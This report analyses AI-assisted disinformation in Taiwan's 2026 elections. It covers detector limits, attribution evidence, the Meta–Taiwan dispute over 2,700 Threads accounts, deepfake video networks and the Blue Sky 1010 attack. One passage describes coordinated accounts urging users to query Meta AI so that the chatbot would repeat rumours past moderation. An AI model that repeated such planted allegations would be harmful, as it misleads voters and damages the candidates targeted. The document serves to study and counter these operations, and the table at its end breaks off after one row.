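A detector may not perform as well on Threads as it did in testing. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of AI-written posts about disasters, cites an earlier test across five platforms, which found that the platform affects how well a detector trains and how well it then works on other platforms. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) found that detection became much less reliable when researchers had no access to the model that wrote the posts. Vanderbilt's researchers could not have known in advance which models the operators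 were using.

### Why cyborg accounts blur the categories

Detectors that label a text as written by either a person or a machine can't properly classify the output of an account that uses both. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in Chinese, using 5,000 texts by people to produce more than 240,000 versions in which AI filled in passages, rewrote the text or worked from notes about it. Across 17 detectors, the average score was 12 per cent lower on these mixed texts than on texts that AI had written almost entirely. The largest drop for a single detector was 44 per cent. Another detector's score fell from 0.98 to 0.67 when AI had only lightly polished a person's writing.

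Part of this decline occurs because the line between "human" and "AI" posts is unclear, not because the detector is poor. If a person writes a post and a chatbot fixes the phrasing, either label is defensible. Ordinary Taiwanese users also edit posts this way, so AI wording is weak evidence that an account is fake.

The cyborg accounts in the November study combined AI-generated pictures with posts by people. *On Capturing the Narrative* describes another arrangement as common in modern campaigns, in which AI drafts large amounts of material and people select, edit and post it.

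Researchers do not agree on what a cyborg is. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites a definition based on detection, under which a cyborg is an account that looks automated at some times and human at others. The paper itself studies "cyborg propaganda", in which verified real people post messages that an organiser's AI has written for them, with no need for fake names or automated accounts. A count of "cyborg accounts" therefore means little unless the researchers explain which tasks AI performed.

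### How a good tool can produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate tool can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if fakes are rare. In an example with invented figures, a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are fake, and a tool catches 95 per cent of the fakes while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of real users. The tool will flag 4,750 fakes and 19,900 of the 995,000 real users, so only about 19 per cent of its flags will be right.

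Suppose researchers also check each flagged account for a second signal, such as repeatedly sharing the same links within minutes of other flagged accounts. This check picks up 80 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of real users. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's, the result improves greatly.

| Invented case | Fakes flagged | Real users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
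| First tool alone | 4,750 | 19,900 | 19% |
| With an independent second check | 3,800 | 995 | 79% |
| With a second check that repeats half the first tool's false alarms | 3,800 | 9,950 | 28% |

The last row shows why the second signal has to be independent. Two programs that both judge writing style would probably flag many of the same real people, such as those who write formally or use a chatbot to tidy their posts. But adding the second check also lets 1,200 of the 5,000 fakes escape, up from 250.

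Some earlier studies seem to have misidentified accounts as bots. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) examined hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as bots, mostly based on results from a popular detection tool called Botometer. They found no bots among these accounts.

People can provide evidence of bots that is independent of detection software. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network, where participants reported accounts they thought were bots. Combining these reports with software's predictions worked better than either alone. Trokhymovych and colleagues also want people involved, and warn against using their detector to ban accounts automatically.

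Starting from a smaller and more suspicious group also makes the flags more accurate. If 2,000 of 10,000 accounts were fake, the first tool in the invented example would flag 1,900 fakes and 160 real users, so 92 per cent of its flags would be right. Investigators often narrow the search, for instance by starting from accounts that share links with a known fake. Narrowing it by opinion is riskier, because if they looked only at accounts that attacked the DPP, everyone they wrongly accused would be a real critic of the government.

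### Clues to who runs an account

Once researchers are confident that an account is fake, they need clues to who operates it. They can weigh each clue by how much more often it would turn up if the operator were in mainland China than if the operator were Taiwanese. A clue that is equally common in both cases doesn't help them tell which is true, however suspicious it looks.

**Posting hours.** Posting during office hours suggests that someone is being paid, but it is almost useless for tracing accounts to China. China and Taiwan share a time zone, so a Taiwanese public relations firm would keep the same hours.

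Operators may also post when their audience is awake. The Russian accounts that Schneider and colleagues studied were busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which is early morning on the American east coast. The researchers took this as an attempt to shape the day's discussions, although it was also mid-afternoon in Moscow, during normal working hours. China and Taiwan share a time zone, so the hour of posting can't separate the operator's schedule from the audience's. Posting dates are a little more helpful, because mainland offices open on some weekend days to make up for long holidays. A burst of activity on those days would point to the mainland.

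Some people from the mainland who have settled in Taiwan write in the mainland's simplified characters, so a post in those characters does not identify a mainland operator.

Conversion errors are stronger evidence. One simplified character, 发, replaces two traditional ones, 發 ("to send out") and 髮 ("hair"), and software that converts simplified text to traditional sometimes picks the wrong one. A lifelong Taipei resident would be unlikely to make that mistake while typing. But someone in Taiwan might copy the text from a mainland website, so repeated errors in an account's own casual posts are better evidence than a single error in a shared article.

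**Location labels.** Some platforms display the country where an account appears to be. A "Taiwan" label does not prove that an account is genuine, because the network that Meta removed in March 2026 used relay servers there. A foreign label does not prove a link to China either. The mainland blocks Meta's services, so users there generally connect through another country, but many Taiwanese people live abroad or use a virtual private network for privacy. A label is most useful when it contradicts the persona's story. If a woman who claims to be posting from her lunch break in Taichung appears to be in another country every day, part of her story is probably false. This helps to show that the account is fake, but reveals little about who runs it.

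**Similar account names.** If dozens of accounts created in the same week have names that follow one pattern, a single operator may have made them all. But platforms often suggest usernames to new members, which explains some patterns. Even a convincing pattern only links the accounts to each other. To link them to China, researchers need other evidence tying at least one of the accounts to an operator there.

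Payments are harder to explain away. According to Jao, advertising in the March case was paid for in Chinese yuan, Hong Kong dollars and Taiwan dollars. The yuan is the strongest evidence of a link to China, because a Taiwanese advertiser addressing Taiwanese readers would have little reason to use it. Hong Kong dollars are weaker evidence, since companies from many countries bank in Hong Kong, and a local advertiser could be expected to use Taiwan dollars. A payment also shows only who paid the bill, which may be an advertising agency working for someone else.

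Company records such as registrations, shareholder lists and government contracts can show who owns a firm and who its customers are, but not whether the firm ran a particular account. For two of the accounts tied to GoLaxy, the engineers' own connections provided that link. Without such a link, evidence that a company has state shareholders does not help establish who is behind a Threads account.

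**Data only the platform holds.** Meta can see the internet addresses, devices, phone numbers and payment details behind its accounts. It can tell when 50 personas that look unrelated to outsiders log in from one phone. Such data is usually the best evidence that accounts share an operator, and often the best evidence of where that operator is. But outsiders can't check the data and have to trust the platform's conclusions. Much academic research also relies on those conclusions, because studies of past campaigns often train their classifiers on accounts that a platform has already attributed. The 99 accounts in *Beyond Content* came from Reddit, and Ariyarathne and colleagues used campaigns that Twitter had identified.

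Several weak clues can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but a chain of inference becomes less certain with each step. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers are 80 per cent sure a company ran an account. If it did, they are 80 per cent sure it was working for a state agency, and if it was, 80 per cent sure the agency ordered this campaign rather than some other work. They should be only about 51 per cent sure that all three claims are true.

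### From "pro-Beijing" to "directed by the Chinese state"

News reports describe the origin of these accounts with several phrases that mean very different things. "Pro-Beijing" describes what an account posts, so it can be judged from the posts alone. A retired teacher in Kaohsiung who posts in favour of unification is pro-Beijing. An operation can also serve Beijing without posting pro-Beijing content, for example by complaining about Taipei's rubbish collection and urging people to stay at home on polling day.

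"China-linked" means that some evidence connects an account to a person, company, network or place in China. The phrase doesn't indicate how good the evidence is. The evidence could be login records that only Meta has seen or a few reposts of a suspicious account, so the reader has to find out what it is. Even a real link doesn't establish official involvement. For example, a fraudster in Fujian who buys and sells Threads accounts is also linked to China.

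"Directed by the Chinese state" is the strongest claim, and means that a government, party or military body ordered or controlled the operation. To support it, researchers need evidence of an instruction, such as a contract specifying the work, a leaked order, a message assigning a task, or testimony from a participant. Intelligence agencies may have intercepted such messages, but outsiders can rarely check.

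The coverage of November and December 2026 falls between these points. The "aligned" groups in Barnes's article could be a contractor or a club of patriotic volunteers. CNA's headline on Doublethink Lab's findings uses "suspected China-linked", which presents even the link as a suspicion. The Reuters report published by AsiaOne uses "China-linked" in its headline, but its first sentence attributes to Taiwan the claim that the accounts "appear to be part of" a Chinese information warfare campaign. A campaign is much more organised than a link implies, though "appear" leaves room for doubt.

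None of these phrases means that researchers found state direction. GoLaxy's weekly report of December 2023 came closer than most evidence to showing it, but the report was a contractor's advice, and an order would have had to come from the state.

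## Taiwan's complaint to Meta and the replies, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, eight days before the vote, Reuters reported that Taiwan's government had flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta as part of a suspected Chinese information warfare campaign. The story relied on three anonymous officials and on internal government reports that Reuters had reviewed. Meta removed the accounts and agreed that they were fake, but it described their posts very differently from how the officials had.

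### Accounts with numbered names

Officials had found the accounts over the previous few weeks, and almost all were less than four months old. One internal report analysed 2,400 of them and sorted them into 27 clusters, according to the Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Within a cluster, the accounts had similar Chinese names and different numbers. According to the report, this suggested that someone had created them in batches.

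About 74 per cent of the 2,400 accounts listed China as their location, around 25 per cent gave none, and 1 per cent, or about two dozen, listed Russia. The authors judged that the accounts were "created in bulk by operators in China or Russia", probably to influence the local elections, which leaves even the country uncertain. Three days earlier, 三立新聞網 had reported on what was probably the same group of accounts, under a headline mentioning both China and Russia. Another headline on its site said the two countries had joined forces to infiltrate Taiwan. Two dozen accounts listing Russia are very weak evidence of a joint operation.

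The Chinese locations are also puzzling, because anyone posing as an ordinary Taiwanese user would want to hide a location in China. Reuters does not explain whether the account holders entered the locations or Threads worked them out. If the holders entered them, they gave away their own disguise, so perhaps the accounts had another purpose or nobody had finished setting them up. If Threads worked them out, the locations are better evidence of where the operators were, but they still don't show who was paying. A business in China that sells followers and likes would also register accounts in batches.

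The age of the accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meta's systems continually disable fake accounts. Most fakes found at any given time will be fairly new, whether or not an election is coming. To link the batches to the vote, officials would have to show that operators created more accounts in those four months than in an ordinary four-month period.

### The AI-generated videos

Taiwan also told Meta about some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. The videos drew 2.35 million interactions, including comments and shares, an average of nearly 1,100 per video. Most of them attacked DPP politicians and policies. Some accused Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, of bullying people when he was a student, but he has denied doing so.

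These accounts clearly attracted more activity than the ones with numbered names. It is uncertain how much of that activity came from real voters, because a few popular videos could have drawn most of it and fake accounts could have posted some of the comments, as they did in the Dragonbridge network. Reuters does not report how officials determined that the videos were made with AI or how they traced them to China. It also does not link them to the roughly 500 fake videos that the BBC and The Reporter investigated.

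Only this part of the complaint describes any use of AI, and it concerns what the accounts posted. A simple script can register 90 accounts with numbered names. Nothing in Reuters' story suggests that AI wrote their posts or invented life stories for them.

### What Meta said

A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company had removed the accounts Taiwan flagged and that its own systems had already disabled many of them. The spokesperson called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said that most lacked followers and none had posted on "election-related topics". Meta would continue to act against accounts that violate its policies, the spokesperson said. Taiwanese officials confirmed that some of the accounts had disappeared.

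Meta's reply is good evidence that the accounts were fake, because the company can see data that outsiders cannot and had disabled many of them without being asked. The reply does not help identify who ran them. Meta named China as the origin of a network it removed in March 2026, but it named no country in its November statement, as reported by Reuters. It may have had no evidence of where the accounts came from, or may not have thought accounts without followers were worth a long investigation.

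The officials' description is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that none of the accounts on the list had posted about the election. One official had told Reuters that the accounts often went from topics such as fortune-telling to attacks on the government and candidates, and then to a refusal to vote. In an earlier 三立新聞網 article, security officials said that the group of more than 2,000 accounts had posted about daily life, group buying, fortune-telling or sport before suddenly switching to long political posts that echoed Beijing's official line and seemed to follow a schedule. Some posed as DPP supporters and others as fortune-tellers. They spread tarot predictions and a false story about money owed to paid online commenters. If Meta is right, the officials must have seen these posts somewhere else.

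### Can both descriptions be right?

One possible explanation is that Meta removed the accounts before their operators started posting about politics. This fits the accounts' age, their lack of followers and the fact that Meta had caught many of them by itself. But in that case the officials could not have seen the accounts turn political, so early removal does not explain where the officials got their description. It would also mean that the election motive in the internal report was a prediction.

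It seems more likely that the officials were describing other accounts. Investigators who have worked on a case for weeks know of many suspicious accounts, and the most striking ones come to mind when a reporter asks what the accounts do. 曾 (2026) wrote in *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉！《路透》揭2700可疑帳號、AI影片鎖定沈伯*, a Newtalk article about the Reuters story, that "some" of the accounts behaved this way, where Reuters had written "often". Even "some" conflicts with Meta's "none" if those accounts were on the list.

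Political accounts of this general kind did exist on Threads. Doublethink Lab described suspected China-linked accounts there in December, and CNA reported that 100 of them had averaged more than 250,000 views each. These can hardly be the accounts that Meta described as mostly having no followers and not posting about the election.

The figure "nearly 2,700" may reflect another mix-up, since the 260 video accounts and the 2,400 in the internal report add up to 2,660. This may be a coincidence, because Reuters presents the video accounts as a separate matter. If the larger figure did include them, Meta's statement cannot have covered the whole list, because a video attacking a mayoral candidate is about the election by any definition.

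Meta might have used a narrow definition of "election-related topics" that left out general complaints about Lai's government. That would explain part of the disagreement, but not attacks on candidates or a promise to stay at home on polling day.

One side may be wrong. Meta looks better if the fake accounts on its platform are harmless, while the officials worked for a government whose party was competing in the election. Meta is better placed to know what the listed accounts posted because it holds the records. But Reuters' story includes neither the list nor any of the posts, so readers cannot check what the accounts posted. A single dated screenshot of a political post from a listed account would refute Meta's "none". Without one, the most reasonable reading is that the 2,700 accounts were mass-produced fakes that few people saw, and that the fortune-tellers who turned against the government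 belonged to some other group.

The officials also told Reuters that they had not identified similar accounts on Instagram, where the Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab team had seen operators building personas. Both findings could be true if officials were looking for batches of similar names, because that search would miss a persona with its own name and months of pictures. The complaint to Meta concerns a cruder type of account, so it does not confirm the Vanderbilt study.

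Most of the suspect material appeared on Facebook, not Threads. In its October report to parliament, the National Security Bureau said that Facebook's share of the disputed messages it had collected had risen to nearly 70 per cent, according to 三立新聞網's *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警：「臉書飆近7成、Threads翻倍」成主戰場* (2026). Threads' share had doubled, but Facebook's share left little more than 30 per cent for all other platforms combined.

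### Beijing's denials

China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond when Reuters asked about the accounts. Its spokeswoman, Zhu Fenglian, had already rejected the general accusation on 4 November, when a reporter asked about warnings from Lai and the DPP that China would use cognitive warfare, gangs and local collaborators to interfere in the elections. Xinhua's *国台办回应赖清德当局称要慎防大陆“认知战”和“介选”* (2026) quotes her as saying that the claim is "made out of nothing" and "turns black into white".

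Zhu then said the DPP itself conducted "cognitive warfare" at every election by spreading false information about interference from the mainland. She said it did this "to cover up its incompetence in government" and to stir up hostility towards the mainland "in order to cheat people out of their votes".

She spoke about the DPP's motives and did not address any particular account, company or video. Reuters published its story on the 2,700 accounts 16 days later, so she could not have addressed those. Her denial is weak evidence either way, because China would issue the same denial whether or not it was running the accounts.

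On 19 August, Zhu had responded to a remark Lai made while campaigning in Kaohsiung, that the results at the end of the year would indicate whether China's strategy towards Taiwan had succeeded. In Phoenix TV's *赖清德炒作“大陆介选”谬论，国台办答凤凰记者问* (2026), Zhu says that by Lai's logic the mainland has interfered if the DPP loses and has not interfered if it wins. This distorts Lai's remark, which was about whether a strategy had worked, and China could interfere and fail. Still, an accusation of interference that depends on who wins would be worthless, and a politician who presents a vote for the other party as a success for Beijing invites the suspicion that he is making one. Investigators can avoid this problem by publishing evidence about particular accounts, which other people can check whatever the result.

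### Warnings, removals and the law

Taiwan's government relied partly on advance rebuttals, in which officials tell the public about a false story before it spreads. This works best when the story is predictable, as with fabricated opinion polls and rumours of vote fraud, two types of election disinformation that police reported in November. A Threads post by a stranger who says she is fed up with politics is much harder to rebut in advance.

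Officials also set up task groups with Meta and other platforms to deal with fake accounts, according to 三立新聞網. In the complaint about the 2,700 accounts, for example, the government drew up a list and Meta decided what to do with it. Meta had already disabled many of the accounts, so the list had less effect than its length suggests. An official from Taiwan's National Security Council told Reuters that Taipei would keep working with allies and "responsible platforms" to prevent foreign forces from affecting elections.

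The government prepared for AI interference from inside Taiwan as well as from abroad, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026). The police often cannot tell the two apart, because an overseas internet address may belong to a virtual private network used by someone in Taiwan. Kuo Shih-chieh of the National Police Agency said that a high proportion of the false posts that were not about the election came from overseas addresses, and that their number had grown significantly in 2026. Chew reported that Kuo believed these posts were meant to make people doubt the government and the democratic system.

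The main law is the Civil Servants Election and Recall Act, which parliament amended in 2023 to deal with deepfakes. Candidates can ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake of themselves. If the police confirm it, platforms and broadcasters have two days to remove it or restrict access, and can be fined up to NT$10 million if they don't. Anyone who spreads false claims to get a candidate elected or defeated can be imprisoned for up to five years, or seven if they use a deepfake of the candidate. The Anti-Infiltration Act, in force since 2020, bans campaigning on the instructions or with the money of a hostile foreign power.

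These laws are a reasonable answer to a forged recording of a candidate, but two days is long enough for a fake that appears on the eve of the vote to circulate until the polls close. The laws are much less useful against personas. A fake Taiwanese woman who writes that the ruling party has let her down and that she won't vote is not a deepfake of a real person, and her posts contain no claim that a court could find false. The Anti-Infiltration Act might apply to whoever runs her account, but prosecutors would have to prove foreign instructions or money, and they cannot easily arrest an operator in China. If the videos about Shen used AI to show him doing or saying something he never did, he could use the deepfake procedure. If an invented narrator only accused him of bullying, he would have to rely on the rules about false claims.

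Politicians on both sides have gone to the police. In October somebody circulated a fake film poster that showed the KMT's mayor of Taipei, Chiang Wan-an, as a gun-carrying hero who eliminates "three evils", one of them Shen. Chiang's campaign office filed a police report and announced on 28 October that it had not made the image. Although the poster looked like a supporter's work, it was more likely to embarrass Chiang than to help him, because it showed him preparing to shoot his opponents.

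### The argument at home

Taiwan's opposition KMT said in a February statement that it opposed interference by external actors, and it rejects being called pro-China. It objects to how the DPP uses the subject. On 28 October, a month before the vote, Lai warned the public to guard against interference from abroad. The next day the KMT's Lee Yen-hsiu responded that the DPP had forgotten it was the ruling party, according to a Yam News headline. Lee presumably meant that a party in charge of the police and the intelligence services should stop interference rather than campaign against it.

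Lai is both president and party chairman, which makes this complaint harder to dismiss. In another headline about the same warning, he tells people not to be too optimistic about the race, as a party chairman would tell supporters. In June, the DPP's China department said recent cases showed China using fake accounts and fan pages run from abroad to influence public opinion, as Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in *民進黨中國事務部：年底選舉將近 小心中國介選升級* (2026). Security officials made much the same point in October and November. A voter who hears both cannot easily tell intelligence warnings from campaign messages.

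Anonymous briefings make the problem worse, because no named official had to explain the difference when Meta contradicted what they said about the Threads accounts. Better evidence would help the government more than further warnings, since an opposition voter has little reason to trust an unnamed official's claims about accounts that attack the DPP.

After prosecutors and investigators questioned the legislator Kao Chin Su-mei, Zhu also accused the DPP of manipulating the justice system to create "green terror" (green is the party's colour), according to a longer Xinhua report of Zhu's 4 November briefing. China's government jails people for what they write online and is poorly placed to complain. But any government can use laws against false statements to pursue its critics, and the 193 suspects in Taiwan's election disinformation cases were Taiwanese. The police figures do not show which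 parties the suspects supported or attacked, so an outsider cannot judge from them whether the police were even-handed.

The timing of the government's warning does not by itself prove a partisan motive, since a warning about election interference is of little use after the election. Kuo also passed up a chance to blame China when a reporter asked where the election disinformation came from. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Radio Free Asia that Taiwan had "legitimate reason to worry" about Chinese interference with the help of AI. He also expected the DPP, which had a stake in the findings, to look for clues connecting damaging disinformation to China.

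Warnings about China have not reliably won local elections, though Zhu claimed they are a trick for doing so. In 2022, the DPP campaigned on national security and resistance to Beijing and had its worst local result in years. Tsai Ing-wen, then the president, resigned as party chair.

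## Other investigations of the same election, November and December 2026

Four more investigations of the 2026 elections became public between late November and 4 December. Three pointed to China. The fourth examined a last-minute attack on Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate in Taipei, and found that it was largely Taiwanese.

### More than 500 fake videos

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and The Reporter, an independent Taiwanese news outlet, investigated videos rather than personas. They found that a China-linked network had published more than 500 fake videos against the DPP in a year. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts with that name. According to 洪's summary for Newtalk, the videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the last four months before the vote. Those four months were about a fifth of the period, so viewing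 rose sharply as the election approached, perhaps because the network published more or because people became more interested in politicians.

Some of the videos contained believable lies. One rumour was that President Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan if war broke out, which his office called completely untrue. The video that spread furthest put Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Shen denied taking drugs and began legal action. Radio Free Asia reported that by 8 November a Taiwanese fact-checking organisation had confirmed that the footage was a deepfake.

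Other videos simply mocked politicians, showing Lai in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes and the former president, Tsai Ing-wen, performing popular dances. Hardly anyone would mistake these for real footage, so the total of 500 includes ridicule as well as deception. The network also revived a claim that Tsai's doctorate from the London School of Economics was fake, although the school had confirmed in 2019 that it was genuine.

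Some KMT candidates appeared in a more favourable light, including Ko Chih-en, who was running for mayor of Kaohsiung. One invented scene showed her fighting Shen in a classroom. This choice of heroes and villains would suit Beijing, but it would suit a KMT supporter in Taiwan equally well.

The watermark is an odd choice for a covert operation because it makes the videos easy to link. It would be more useful to someone who wanted credit or a following. It is good evidence that the videos had a common source, but not that the accounts sharing them had a common operator, since anyone can repost a marked video.

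Producing this many videos doesn't require a large organisation either. Five hundred a year is about ten a week, which one person with a video generator could manage. In *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election*, Mandarin Peel followed an account that switched to mostly AI-generated clips in October 2025, soon after OpenAI released its Sora 2 video generator. Over the next 16 days it published 60 per cent more videos than in the 16 days before. Average views per video hardly changed, so the account's total views rose from just over 600,000 to nearly a million. One account is a small sample, but Jerry Yu, a senior analyst at Doublethink Lab, similarly told Mandarin Peel that propagandists had mainly used AI to work faster, not to make their videos more convincing.

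Official records would make such videos look rare. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) found that nobody had used the official procedure for removing election deepfakes to report one in the three years since parliament created it. Lin blamed safeguards that lawmakers had added to protect free speech.

### The link to Borderless

The journalists tied the network to China partly through a Chinese company called Borderless, which was linked to some of the accounts that spread the videos. Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan also mixed simplified characters into their posts, and many listed their location as mainland China or Hong Kong. The accounts posted mainly during office hours.

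The characters and locations are better evidence than the office hours, because both contradict the accounts' claim to be Taiwanese. Together they make it likely that mainland operators ran many of the accounts, though whoever shared a video did not necessarily make it.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau had already accused Borderless of cognitive warfare against Taiwan. "Borderless" looks like another translation of Wubianjie (literally "no boundary"), the company the bureau had accused in January of running content farms through Facebook pages. If so, the "Boundless Group" that an expert described to Focus Taiwan in June is probably also the same company.

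The bureau's and the journalists' attributions support each other only if each identified Borderless independently. If the journalists found the videos on accounts that the bureau had already tied to the company, their attribution depends on the bureau's. 洪 does not explain how the journalists made the connection.

Even a firm link to Borderless would not show who its customer was. SETN (三立新聞網) claimed in the headline of *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026) that the BBC had found the "real culprit", but its article reported only that the clues pointed to a Chinese company. Experts who discussed the findings saw an organised campaign to crowd out policy debate, divide society and weaken trust in democracy. A company that earns money from traffic might also mock famous politicians because mockery attracts viewers.

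The KMT had faced the same difficulty in its October 2025 leadership race, when its own politicians made the accusation. A deepfake showed one candidate, Hau Lung-pin, kissing a city councillor at a press conference. Hau blamed people using overseas accounts to try to influence the race, and his close ally Jaw Shaw-kong directly accused China.

Much of the AI-made material in that race supported Cheng Li-wun, who won. YouTube channels that had posted heart-warming stories about Taiwanese kindness, wildlife documentaries or erotic fiction switched to videos of deepfaked women praising her. Yu considered the videos' simplified-character subtitles strong evidence of a mainland origin. Mandarin Peel used a database of the videos and found that new mentions of Cheng peaked the week after she announced her candidacy. It took the burst of near-identical clips as a sign of coordination.

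After the race, most of the channels went back to harmless material, mainly gossip about Chinese entertainers. A political network waiting for the next election would do this, but so would a business that follows whatever is popular. Mandarin Peel concluded that it was easy to show that China was probably involved, but impossible to prove it.

### Columns under the names of Taiwanese scholars

On 25 November, three days before the vote, 三立新聞網 reported that Taiwanese security agencies had uncovered content farms and Facebook pages set up by Beijing, including "WeTalk" and 自由衛隊 (roughly, "Freedom Guard"). These automatically republished news from pro-China media and also ran columns under the names of dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars without their permission. The columns attacked the government and were pessimistic about Taiwan's security, in line with Chinese messaging.

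An operator who steals a scholar's name gets an established reputation without spending the months it takes to earn trust for an invented persona. A suspicious reader who looks up the name will find a real person with a university post. However, the scholar can expose the forgery in a single statement.

This makes the first question, whether the material is fake, easier to answer here than in the other investigations. An investigator can ask the scholars whether they wrote the columns, without needing a classifier. The investigator should also ask whether they had published the same text elsewhere, because content farms often copy articles, and a genuine column reprinted without permission is stolen rather than forged.

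The agencies said the operators combined AI with fake accounts to reach more people, which does not establish whether AI wrote the columns. A language model could imitate a scholar who has published a lot, but so could a competent writer. The agencies also noted that the accounts were active during office hours.

The claim that Beijing set up the sites is the strongest about an operator in any of the four investigations, and it has the least public evidence. Unnamed agencies made the claim five days after Reuters reported that Meta had contradicted unnamed officials about nearly 2,700 Threads accounts. Evidence of who registered the sites or paid to host them would help to test it. The Mainland Affairs Council, the government body that handles relations with China, urged the public to be alert.

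Taiwan's deepfake procedure would not help the scholars, because a forged column is neither audio nor video.

### Doublethink Lab's Threads accounts

After the vote, Doublethink Lab published findings on suspected China-linked Threads accounts that had targeted the elections with thousands of posts, most of them critical of the DPP, CNA reported on 4 December. Posts from 100 of the accounts had attracted more than 25 million views.

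Those 100 accounts were only part of the group. If the lab chose the ones with the most views, they would average far more views than a typical account. A random sample of 100 would be much better evidence of how widely the whole operation spread.

The findings concern suspected links to China and the number of views. Neither depends on AI, since people can also write posts criticizing the DPP. The study is therefore stronger evidence that China-linked accounts were active on Threads than that AI ran them.

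Neither CNA nor webindia123 says whether these accounts overlap with those in the Vanderbilt study. Some overlap seems likely, because Doublethink Lab worked on both studies, both covered Threads during the same campaign, and both found accounts attacking the DPP. These accounts were "mostly" critical, so they could also have included some of the supposed DPP supporters that the Vanderbilt team described. But the Vanderbilt team may have started from a different group, since it was looking for signs of AI and some of the accounts it studied had begun on Instagram.

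How much the December study adds depends on whether the two sets of accounts overlap. If they are largely the same, the lab has published more about one operation, which should be counted only once. If they are different, there were more suspect accounts than either study found alone. Even then, the second study would not be independent confirmation, because the same organisation helped to judge both sets. Shen reportedly founded that organisation, and most of the accounts criticised Shen's party. An outside team could settle both problems by comparing the two lists of accounts and checking a sample of each.

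### The Blue Sky 1010 attack

Taiwan AI Labs, which had counted troll accounts in the 2024 race, studied short videos in the 2026 campaign with the German Institute Taipei, Germany's representative office in Taiwan. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, shared the main findings on Threads. According to SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* (2026), the study found that a network of accounts promoted "Blue Sky 1010" (藍色天空1010), an anonymous website that published damaging personal allegations about Shen.

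Up to 90 per cent of the posts appeared in the last 72 hours before the election, which left Shen and the platforms little time to respond. Most of the attack also came too late for the Vanderbilt study to cover.

The lab identified 641 accounts that it considered coordinated and inauthentic. They published few posts but commented often on other people's Facebook posts. A comment under a popular post reaches that post's readers even if the commenter has no followers, so an operator can skip the months of work that a persona needs. The accounts also moved from one issue to another, which suggests that somebody kept them to reuse.

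One tactic did involve AI, but the accounts used it to get around moderation rather than to write posts or invent people. They encouraged users to put questions to Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Presumably a comment telling readers to ask the chatbot about a candidate contains no allegation for a moderator to remove. If the chatbot then repeated the rumour, readers might trust it more than they would trust a stranger.

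The lab concluded that the operation was highly local because it found that no Chinese state media took part and few of the posts came from abroad. Neither finding is conclusive, since an operator in China can route traffic through Taiwan, as the network that Meta removed in March did, and a covert operation has good reason to keep state media out of it. Still, the lab had no obvious reason to prefer this result. In 2024 it compared troll groups with state media and reported the similarities it found. Taiwan's government had also backed the lab's earlier work, and an attack by Taiwanese people on the ruling party's candidate does not fit that government's warnings about China.

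"Local" describes where the operation took place and does not identify who ran it. Blue is the KMT's colour, but anyone can choose a name for an anonymous website. The accounts could have belonged to a campaign team, a public relations firm or committed volunteers. A Taiwanese firm could also have been working for a foreign customer, which the origin of the posts would not reveal.

### Taiwanese campaigns' own use of AI

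Taiwanese campaigners also used AI openly. In August 2026 the KMT introduced an AI-generated spokeswoman, Cheng Hsiao-wen. She looks rather like the party's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, and their names differ by one character. She appeared in short videos about cash handouts, the defence budget and food safety, according to *从助选到介选 AI如何改变选战？* (2026), an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Her name and face are invented, as a covert persona's are, but the party announced who she was and what she was for.

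Some political satirists also use AI openly. Wei Chun-yu, a former head of the KMT's new media department, leads a team that became popular during the 2025 recall campaign with a cartoon about "Principal Laier", whose name sounds like "liar" and alludes to Lai. The cartoon passed 400,000 views in four days. The team had to draw some of it by hand but made its 2026 series, about a character called Brother Cat, entirely with AI. Wei told Lianhe Zaobao that the same animation would have cost ten times as much without AI. He said the team made the series on its own initiative to support Chiang Wan-an's re-election as mayor of Taipei.

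In one episode, a curly-haired man walks into Brother Cat's living room with a syringe and says that he can't get through a day without his "drug". The character's name is a pun on "Ocean Current", the nickname of Shen's campaign, and the joke refers to Shen's disputed remarks on drug policy. The China-linked network's most popular video also showed Shen with drugs. That video is a deepfake that a viewer might believe, while the episode is a signed cartoon, but both use the same line of attack. An investigator who traced accounts by their message alone could mistake Wei's audience for a Chinese operation, and a Chinese operator who wants to sound Taiwanese can copy an attack already circulating in Taiwan.

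Both examples come from the KMT's side, but this does not mean that only one party used AI. Chuang Po-chung, a journalism professor at Taiwan's Chinese Culture University, called 2026 the first year of AI campaigning and said that campaigns now used AI widely at different stages of their work. Much of this use, such as drafting leaflets or following online opinion, is not deceptive.

The share of covert manipulation that came from within Taiwan remains unknown. The investigations counted different things (videos, accounts and scholars' names) and chose what to examine in different ways, so their totals cannot be added or compared. Police records don't establish the share either. The suspects in the election disinformation cases were Taiwanese, but police in Taiwan can identify and question a suspect in Taichung much more easily than one in Qinhuangdao.

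The Blue Sky 1010 findings show that a Taiwanese operation could be large, coordinated and well timed, so those qualities are weak evidence of Chinese involvement in other operations.

| Investigators | Material | Reported scale | Role of AI | Claim about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC Verify and The Reporter | Fake videos against the DPP | More than 500 videos; tens of millions of views | Made the videos | China-linked; some accounts connected to Borderless |
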